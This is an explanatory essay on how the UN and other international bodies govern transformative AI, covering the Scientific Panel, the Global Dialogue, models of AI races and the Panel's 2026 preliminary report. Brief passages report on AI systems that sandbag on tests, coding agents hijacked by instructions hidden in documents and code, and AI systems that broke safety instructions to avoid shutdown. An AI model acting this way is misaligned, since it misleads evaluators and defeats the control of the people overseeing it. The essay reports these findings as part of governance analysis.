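# Policy recommendations for the United Nations and other international bodies on governing transformative AI

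## What the UN can do and what it has set up for AI

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt by states to agree on how companies and governments may build and use AI systems, and how to share the knowledge and equipment behind them. Much of it takes place in the multilateral system, which is centred on the United Nations (UN) and consists of the bodies, treaties and procedures through which many states act together. Researchers, officials and campaigners have made many recommendations to the UN and other international bodies, ranging from little more than a shared scientific assessment of AI to a treaty with inspectors who check that states comply.

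The more ambitious proposals concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition depends on effects on society, two people can agree on what a system does and still disagree on whether it qualifies. Frontier AI is a simpler term for the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so it refers to different systems as newer models are released. Developers train and run these systems on large amounts of computing power, or compute, which is measured in operations or chips. Policymakers are interested in compute because counting chips is easier than measuring what a model can do.

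Frontier AI systems now do skilled technical work with little help. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September. The UN's main recommendations on AI date from 2024, before either result.

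### The organs and their powers

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, the Assembly may discuss any question within the scope of the UN Charter (the organisation's founding treaty), start studies, approve the UN budget and create subsidiary bodies. Budgetary questions and recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, and most other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations that states do not have to follow, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for organisers of student simulations.

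Within the UN itself, however, the Assembly's decisions to approve spending or set up a committee take effect, and UN staff carry them out. The Assembly can therefore create a panel on AI by resolution, but it cannot oblige a government or company to give the panel information or act on its findings.

The Security Council can bind states, but most of its resolutions create no mandatory obligations. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law*, the exceptions are those adopted under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, which deals with threats to the peace and acts of aggression. Under the Charter, a decision on anything beyond procedure needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, including all five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), so each of the five holds a veto. This seriously limits what the Council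 can do about AI, because the leading developers are in the United States and China, and the only organ that could impose an obligation on those two countries cannot do so against the will of either.

The Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrative officer and heads the Secretariat, its permanent staff. Under the United Nations Charter, the Secretary-General carries out tasks assigned by the other organs and may bring to the Security Council any matter that could threaten international peace. The Secretary-General cannot commit a state to anything, but can bring people together and publish their conclusions. António Guterres used this power in 2023 to start the process that led to the UN's present AI bodies.

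The UN system also includes specialised agencies, which have their own member states, governing bodies and budgets. Two matter most for AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) works on technical standards and helps countries put AI to use. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, produced a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The Assembly can encourage these agencies to take up a subject but does not run them. The agencies have no more power than the Assembly to make a state follow their advice.

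### Resolutions, declarations, treaties and consensus

A resolution is the formal text of a decision by a UN organ, and its legal force depends on which organ adopted it and under what power. A declaration sets out principles. The Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* describes it as generally non-binding, though it may carry political or moral force. States do not sign or ratify it. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding in international law, but only on the states that join it. They usually join by ratification, in which a government confirms its consent after getting any approval its constitution requires. States can negotiate a treaty at the UN, but no vote there can make a country a party to it.

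An international agreement's title does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. Conventions, covenants and protocols are all treaties. The Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which UN member states agreed on digital cooperation, is an annex to a General Assembly resolution, though its name sounds like a treaty's. The states that adopted it made political promises to each other, and ignoring them does not break the law.

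Most such texts pass by consensus, which means adoption without a formal objection and without a vote. UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on trade law, collected the UN's legal opinions on the term, which distinguish consensus from unanimity. A delegation may dislike a paragraph, put its reservation on the record and still let the text pass. Consensus does not change a text's legal status, so a recommendation that every state accepts remains a recommendation. Any member may ask for a vote, and the organ must then hold one even if the majority would prefer not to.

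That last right differs from a veto because a state that calls a vote in the Assembly can lose it, and the resolution then passes anyway. Diplomats still work hard to avoid votes, and the Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus. It cannot enforce them, so it relies on governments to carry them out by choice, and those that voted against a resolution are less likely to do so. Seeking consensus tends to produce wording that no state objects to, which critics, according to UNCITRAL, call the "lowest common denominator".

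### From an advisory report to resolution 79/325

The Assembly adopted its first resolutions devoted to AI in 2024. According to the South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), the 21 March resolution (78/265) dealt with safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and the 1 July resolution (78/311) dealt with helping countries build AI capacity. Both are recommendations, and neither created a new institution.

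The High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened in October 2023, dealt with institutions. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in their personal capacity. The United Nations selected them from more than 2,000 nominations. The body published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The final report drew on 18 expert discussions with more than 500 participants and on over 250 written submissions.

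Its best-known finding is that, of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, seven countries had joined all and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. The initiatives, which the members chose, included the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The count leaves out the UNESCO recommendation and the two Assembly resolutions, so it measures exclusion from selective groups, not from all international texts on AI.

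The report deliberately recommends light measures. The members considered but declined to recommend an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. In their view, nobody had yet made the case for one, and governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. They focused on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year and on near-term opportunities and risks. They named developments that might change their conclusion, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain. Their seven recommendations were therefore a plan for the AI of 2024, and it would be a mistake to judge them as a plan for transformative AI.

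On 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out, the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. States had no time to negotiate a response to the report, but they had been working on the Compact for much of that year, alongside the Advisory Body, and already had its interim report. In the Compact, UN member states committed to creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to governments and other interested parties, but left the terms of both to be decided later.

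Settling the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue took most of 2025. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* starts with an informal consultation on 17 January, followed by a first full draft on 19 March and a fifth reading by 12 May. On 26 August, the UN General Assembly (2025) adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning of* the Panel and the Dialogue. UN General Assembly records show that it passed without a vote.

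Some of the clauses that made this agreement possible also restrict the two bodies. Both must keep to the non-military domain, so their remit excludes autonomous weapons and military uses of frontier models. The Secretariat must support them from existing resources, and the Assembly invited states, companies and foundations to add voluntary contributions, which must be public. Neither body is permanent, and the Assembly may decide whether to continue their terms of reference when it reviews the Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

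The Assembly had reached consensus in August 2025, but it held a vote on the next step, appointing the Panel's 40 members for a term beginning on 12 February 2026. The United Nations recorded 117 states in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The remaining 72 members did not vote. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote. The appointments went ahead despite the recorded opposition of the United States, the country with the strongest AI companies.

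### What became of the seven recommendations

None of the seven recommendations passed through these negotiations entirely intact. The table gives their state in early December 2026.

| Recommendation (September 2024) | What exists now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel on AI | The Scientific Panel, with 40 members | Adopted, with a narrower mandate |
| 2. Policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year | The Global Dialogue, once a year | Adopted, weakened |
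| 3. AI standards exchange | An online database of standards | Adopted in part |
| 4. Capacity development network | A network still taking shape | Under way |
| 5. Global fund for AI | A target and a set of financing options, but no fund | Weakened |
| 6. Global AI data framework | No framework for AI training data | Dropped |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | An office for digital technology in general | Adopted in a broader form |

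The panel and the dialogue fared best, probably because the Assembly could create both on its own authority, with no treaty and hardly any money. The Advisory Body had wanted the panel to issue an annual report, quarterly digests and special reports on emerging risks. The Assembly settled on one annual summary report, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. The panel could use these briefs to give early warnings, so the loss of the digests and special reports may matter little.

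The dialogue falls further short of what the Advisory Body proposed. It meets half as often, for two days at most. The Advisory Body also wanted states to be able to use it to voluntarily report serious AI incidents, meaning those that overwhelm a national authority, but the topics the Assembly listed for it do not include incidents. Attendance at the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, was high, with delegations from 163 countries according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

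Sceptics doubt that either body will matter. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that bodies seeking consensus move too slowly for AI, that the UN cannot enforce its resolutions, and that its funding depends on member states, above all the United States. The Assembly does lack enforcement power, but this matters less for these two bodies because neither issues rules that need enforcing. The funding objection is harder to answer because the Assembly created both without assigning them new funds.

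The Advisory Body envisioned the standards exchange as a register of definitions and standards and a forum where experts would debate the standards and identify gaps. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that ITU proposed the register at a summit in India in October 2024, together with two standards bodies outside the UN, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The register now exists as ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, which covers more than 870 standards and related publications, some still in development. Such a database helps officials find a standard but does little to help them judge its quality. To address quality, the three organisations have so far offered a general pledge, made in Seoul in December 2025, to cooperate on AI standards.

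Recommendations 4 and 5 both depend on funding. By mid-2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The Advisory Body wanted such centres to offer researchers compute and training data as well as courses, but nomination does not yet guarantee the compute or the data.

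During the Compact's negotiation, the proposed fund was reduced to a request that the Secretary-General provide "innovative voluntary financing options" that take the Advisory Body's idea into account (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). Guterres submitted a report on those options in July 2025 and told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the target was $3 billion (UN News, 2026). For comparison, the Secretary-General put the Compact's entire effect on the 2025 United Nations budget at about $3.3 million, roughly a thousandth of that target.

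The Advisory Body had asked for a small AI office that drew on existing staff. On 31 December 2024, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*, the Assembly approved an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which absorbed the existing office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. The new office matches the request in size and staffing, but it does not work only on AI. UN ODET's *Who we are* also lists quantum technologies, support for the Internet Governance Forum and the follow-up to the Compact.

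Only the data framework has no real successor. The Advisory Body wanted common standards on where AI training data come from and how developers may use them, along with model agreements for sharing data across borders. It suggested that UNCITRAL might start the process. In the Compact, states instead asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance in general, where AI training data may come up as one subject among many.

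## The argument for governing AI internationally

The case for an international enforcement agency, which in the Advisory Body's view nobody had yet made, rests on the same four premises as the case for much weaker international bodies:

1. Some harms from advanced AI cross borders.
2. States and firms acting alone take too little care, because each bears the whole cost of its own caution and gets only part of the benefit.
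3. An agreement can change this.
4. A body open to all states adds something that national laws and small groups of states cannot.

Someone could accept that states need an agreement on AI and still see no role for the UN, so the last premise needs its own defence.

### Harms that cross borders

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that the dangerous capabilities of powerful general-purpose AI systems create global externalities, meaning harms to people who had no part in the decisions that caused them. The influenza epidemic of 1977–78 is a precedent from biology. It probably came from a research laboratory, according to genetic evidence cited in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), and people who caught it in other countries had no say in that laboratory's precautions.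 An AI system that helped someone make a pathogen, or that escaped its developer's control, could similarly harm people in other countries who had no say in the developer's precautions.

A sceptic can answer that AI accidents are not much like epidemics. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on AI liability, suggests that a slow government response to an AI incident may do less damage than a slow response to a pandemic or a financial crisis. National courts can also deal with many AI harms after the fact. For example, when someone uses a model to make sexual images of another person without consent, the victim and offender may well be subject to the same country's laws.

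The premise still holds, since it requires only that some harms cross borders. But the evidence for the worst harms is mostly expert opinion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of permanently losing control of AI. Surveys like this measure what researchers believe, and they may be wrong. Still, a government that gives their answers even modest weight has a reason to care what foreign developers do.

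### Why each actor alone takes too little care

A company that spends six extra months testing a model pays for the whole delay. If the tests prevent a disaster, most of the people protected are not the company's customers or shareholders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by 29 governments, describes this as a market failure. It adds that governments may face a similar choice between speed and safety, particularly if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would also divert time and money from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

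Developers do have their own reasons to be careful. Winter and Bullock acknowledge in *Radical Optionality* that a catastrophic failure would damage a company's reputation and invite regulation. A large enough catastrophe would also destroy the developer, which gives it a reason to avoid one even without a treaty. It is also unclear whether states are racing for the same thing. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) mention evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models and China on spreading their use.

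Self-interest produces some care, but a developer weighs only its own losses while keeping the full advantage of arriving early. Gan (2026) formalises this for competing laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model of a race between three laboratories, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Whether self-interest makes developers careful enough depends on the size of the prize and of the risk, which is why researchers have turned to formal models.

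### Models of technology races

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

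The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), or total safety if that figure is above 1. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero.

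Surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows any capability, 33% when each team knows its own, and 42% when each also knows its rival's. The risk is highest in the last case because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

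These results depend on strong assumptions: the highest score always wins, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, and the teams cannot make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the first assumption. In their model of two states, a lead only raises the probability of victory, and they call the size of this effect decisiveness. In a highly decisive race, even a small lead almost guarantees victory. Risk rises with decisiveness across most of the cases they examine, because cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning by more.

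Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that know each other's capabilities run more risk than states that know only their own when decisiveness is high, but less when it is lower, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less. Secrecy can speed up a race, as it did in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile arsenal, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By the time the United States learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

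An international body that reported each country's progress could therefore calm a race in its early, uncertain stages and worsen it near the end. That conclusion is tentative because the model fixes decisiveness and research budgets in advance and does not let states negotiate, spy on each other or choose what to disclose.

### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration do not estimate any real risk. Two states each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast, and they share a prize of 10. Each gets 5 if they make the same choice. Otherwise, the fast state gets 8 and the careful one gets 2. If there is a catastrophe, the prize is lost and each state loses 20. The probability of a catastrophe is *p* if both states are fast, *p*/2 if only one is, and zero if neither is.

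| Choices | Payoffs at *p* = 0.1 | Payoffs at *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 each | 5 each |
| One fast, one careful | 6.6 (fast), 0.9 (careful) | 3.8 (fast), −1.3 (careful) |
| Both fast | 2.5 each | −2.5 each |

The 6.6, for instance, is the expected payoff from a 95% chance of gaining 8 and a 5% chance of losing 20. At *p* = 0.1, a state does better by going fast whether its rival is careful (6.6 against 5) or fast (2.5 against 0.9). Both therefore go fast and get 2.5 each, although each would get 5 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At *p* = 0.3, a state does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

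The switch comes at *p* = 3/14, or about 0.21, where a lone fast state's payoff, 8 − 14*p*, falls to the 5 it would get from joint care. The threshold is the same when the rival is fast. What the two states need therefore depends on their beliefs about risk. If they correctly believe that *p* is 0.1, more evidence will not stop them racing, and only an enforceable agreement can get them to joint care. If *p* is 0.3 and they have underestimated it, evidence that both trust is enough, and a body like the Scientific Panel might in principle supply it.

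The choice also depends on how much states believe they would gain by winning. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers. If a lone fast state got 6 and its rival 4, care would become the better choice once the risk rose above about 0.08, so it would already be better at *p* = 0.1.

Shared evidence of the danger does less to prevent a race if one reckless state is enough to cause the full risk, as Abraham and colleagues assume. Under that assumption, at *p* = 0.3 in the example, a lone fast state gets −0.4, its careful rival gets −4.6, and two fast states still get −2.5 each. Each state then does best by matching the other. Joint care and a race are both stable, and a state that expects its rival to cheat will go fast even if it fully understands the danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust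 dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. States in this position need assurance about each other as well as evidence about AI.

Roussel and colleagues capture all of these situations in one model, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Suppose two equally capable states compete for a winner-take-all prize, with little uncertainty about the technology. Under the model's formulas, racing is the only stable outcome if the states judge the harm from losing control to be less than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning safely. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does, and between these two thresholds the outcome depends on trust.

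*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the players race however large the catastrophe is, because a loss they share cancels out when each compares its options. The altered example is similar once the rival is fast. A state then has the same chance of losing 20 whether or not it is careful, so that loss gives it no reason to slow down. But the result does not hold in general, because it fails wherever one state's care lowers the total risk.

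An experiment with human players also counts against relying on evidence alone. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose repeatedly between a safe step forward and an unsafe step that was 50% longer. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe step. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so or when they had fallen behind. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test a shared catastrophe. The findings about opponents also came from exploratory analysis. I still expect some of this behaviour in governments, which also watch their rivals closely.

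The example is highly simplified. Both states have the same payoffs and beliefs, and each decides only once, choosing either Careful or Fast. The example leaves out companies that lobby, politicians who face elections, and third countries, which would suffer in a catastrophe but have no share of the prize. It also assumes that care removes all risk and that joint delay has no downside, although slower AI development would postpone medical and economic benefits.

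### Whether an agreement can change the outcome

In the original example at *p* = 0.1, a state gains 1.6 by going fast, whatever its rival does. An agreement that penalizes going fast by more than 1.6 removes this incentive if inspectors catch every cheat. If they catch only half, the penalty has to exceed 3.2. The penalty could be lost trade or just the other state's return to racing.

Gan compares three laboratories racing each other with the same three under a common rule. In the race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. The common rule lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. If only one laboratory holds back, its rivals slow down only partly and much of the benefit is lost. The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting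 group, and the rule nearly halts capability research, reducing it from 50% of compute to 0.06%. The difference between a common rule and lone restraint is therefore more informative than the percentages.

The content of an agreement also matters. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

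Sceptics think any agreement on the speed of AI development would collapse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disagrees with them, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects arms control around superintelligence to be extremely unstable. He thinks a country that fell months behind might never catch up, and that "breakout", a sudden dash by one side, would be too easy.

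This is a serious objection, and formal work supports part of it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. At low risk the firms only race, at middling risk they may either race or hold back, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint can therefore hold without an outside enforcer. It is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) similarly concludes that an agreement between countries holds only while each side still has time to respond to a secret advance.

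Aschenbrenner's objection is thus strongest against an agreement that starts late and has poor monitoring. Faster detection and response would extend how long an agreement can hold. An early start would also help in the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' game, where cooperation is easier while the decisive breakthrough is unlikely to come in the next round. Neither point shows that states would sign such an agreement before a crisis.

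### What a body open to all states adds

National law reaches the companies that operate in a country and the products they sell there. It cannot make a foreign laboratory more careful, even if an accident there would do damage at home. A minilateral agreement, made among a small, selected group of states, can reach further, and there is a good case for seeking nothing broader. Roussel and colleagues justify a model with only two states on the grounds that computing infrastructure and talent are highly concentrated. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, their agreement would cover most frontier AI development, and they could negotiate it without involving 191 other governments. Winter and Bullock likewise recommend that governments share information about capabilities and risks with close allies.

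This objection largely succeeds for an agreement to restrain the leading developers, because an open body cannot replace a bargain between the countries that have something to give up. The advantage of an open body is that it can cover more countries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that shared standards and incident reports work only if they cover the actors and activities behind a hazard, and that coordination has to close gaps between countries without making their laws identical. A pact between two powers leaves such gaps everywhere else, and they would matter more as other states became able to build advanced systems. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more competitors, which is a reason to involve those states before they start competing.

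Some functions also benefit from wide membership, unlike a bargain over speed. Of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues describe, a commission to build expert consensus and a body to spread access to AI would both be more useful if most countries took part. A joint safety research project could work with only a few. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares such research to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but share safety information.

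Finally, the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's count would also suffer in a catastrophe that crossed borders. Two rivals bargaining in private have little reason to consider those losses, just as a company has little reason to consider the losses of people who are not its customers. An open body cannot force the rivals to consider them, but it lets other governments put those losses on the record and ask for terms that take them into account.

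## Shared scientific assessment of AI

Evidence by itself can stop two states from racing if both have underestimated the danger and both trust whoever corrects them. Scientific assessment is meant to provide such evidence. Experts collect the research on a question, judge how strong it is, and set out what researchers know, where they disagree, and what nobody has studied yet.

A scientific assessment reviews findings that others have already made, including the results of model tests. It differs from original research, which produces new findings by experiment or measurement, and from testing itself, in which a company or government institute runs a particular system through a set of tasks to find out, for example, how well it can break into computers. Policy advice goes further than assessment because it tells governments what to do, as the High-level Advisory Body did in its seven recommendations.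 At the Scientific Panel's first meeting, Guterres called the earlier body's work policy-oriented and the Panel's scientific, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

Assessors find it hard to stay out of policy altogether. The UN Scientific Panel on AI is not allowed to recommend policies, but its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a move from policing online content to regulating the systems that spread it as the "most urgent governance shift". A finding that one kind of regulation prevents more harm than another can be scientific, but calling it the most urgent also depends on how much one cares about that harm compared with others, which research cannot settle.

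### How the Panel works

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN Scientific Panel on AI between 25 September and 31 October 2025, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Guterres then proposed a list of 40, and the General Assembly appointed all of them in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The selectors looked first for expertise, then for a mix of disciplines, regions and sexes, and also considered government nominations. The Panel has 19 women and 21 men. No country has more than two members, and the United States and China have two each.

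Members serve for three years and do not represent their governments or employers. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The main task of the UN Scientific Panel on AI is to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI and present it to the Global Dialogue. The first full report should be ready for the Dialogue's second meeting, in New York in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Besides producing this report and the thematic briefs, members can form working groups, consult outside experts and update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

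Several rules protect the Panel's independence. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. They have also promised, as UN experts, not to seek or accept instructions from a government or anyone else. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO, but the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. No UN body reviews or approves the findings.

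### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Panel had about three months between its first meeting and the preliminary report. Members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. In the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, Ressa said they had written the text in about a month and a half, using figures through May.

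Members say they broadly agree with the report, though none has to endorse every point. Ressa called it the minimum on which all 40 agreed, and said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. Negotiating to a shared minimum makes exaggeration unlikely, but it can also remove warnings that many members think are right. The report is therefore better evidence of what a diverse group of experts will accept than of what a typical member expects.

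The findings cover seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The UN Scientific Panel on AI reports rapid and possibly accelerating progress in AI capabilities. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best result on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. One study measured software tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them, and found that the length of task leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Scores like these can overstate a model's abilities if it has memorised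 published answers, or understate them if it recognises that it is being tested for dangerous skills and deliberately does badly.

According to the findings on safeguards, developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some companies hold back models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they set that level themselves and nobody outside the company verifies it. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to voluntary codes, but few include a way to measure whether they work. Technical defences are also weak. Attackers who hid instructions in documents and code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

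The Panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel concludes that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophe. It does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but in the models of the previous section, whether a government should race depends on that probability.

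The disagreement the Panel records is clearest in economics. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel attributes the difference to national institutions, but the American figure covers only young workers, so institutions may not explain all of it. Forecasts differ even more. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply.

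The Panel also lists topics on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including biological misuse. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a dangerous pathogen, but researchers do not know how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

### The Panel beside two other assessments

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes a team of 96 experts, with nominations from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, and support from the British government. The report was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. It focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the Scientific Panel must also cover benefits.

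| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Governments and international organisations nominate experts | Leaders elected by governments choose the authors |
| Who approves the text | The Panel | The chair and the writers | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| Speed | Every year, with briefs in between | About every year | Six to seven years per cycle |
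| Access to company data | No right to demand it | No right to demand it | No right to demand it, but less need for it |

Agreement between the two AI assessments is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be. The assessments share a chair, and the Scientific Panel repeatedly cites the 2026 Safety Report, including for the Panel's central argument about evidence arriving too late. The Panel differs in that the General Assembly appointed it and it must report to a meeting of all member states. This gives governments that had no part in the Safety Report a stake in the result.

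The IPCC gives governments a much larger role. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments help define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A government that has approved a summary will find it harder to dismiss later. But this process is slow. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold over a six-year IPCC cycle, and the chapters drafted first would describe systems that nobody still used.

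Climate scientists can also measure the atmosphere without permission from oil companies, whereas outside researchers cannot study an AI model that a company uses only internally. At the launch, Ressa said that official statisticians and independent evaluators needed access to company data in a form that protects users' privacy. Without that access, an assessment of frontier AI depends on what the developers publish.

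### Disputes over the design

Before states had settled the Panel's terms, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a design intended to balance scientific rigour with political legitimacy. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, the expert committee would have no members with direct ties to industry or government, but each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. Companies and civil society would each have an advisory council. The working groups would report twice a year and produce special reports on urgent topics.

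States adopted the open call for candidates and the Secretary-General's list from the proposal. They settled on one report a year and did not exclude people who work for AI companies. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, by the Panel's figures, so they have much of the relevant expertise, which is a reason to include their employees. The limit Morse and colleagues proposed would have kept some of these experts in the working groups without giving them a vote on the committee.

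Industry ties are a greater concern when they are undisclosed. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the Panel has published no declarations of its members' interests. The Panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. Among other bodies, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish every declaration, set up a standing committee and adopt rules on when members must step aside. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's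 money to a particular piece of work.

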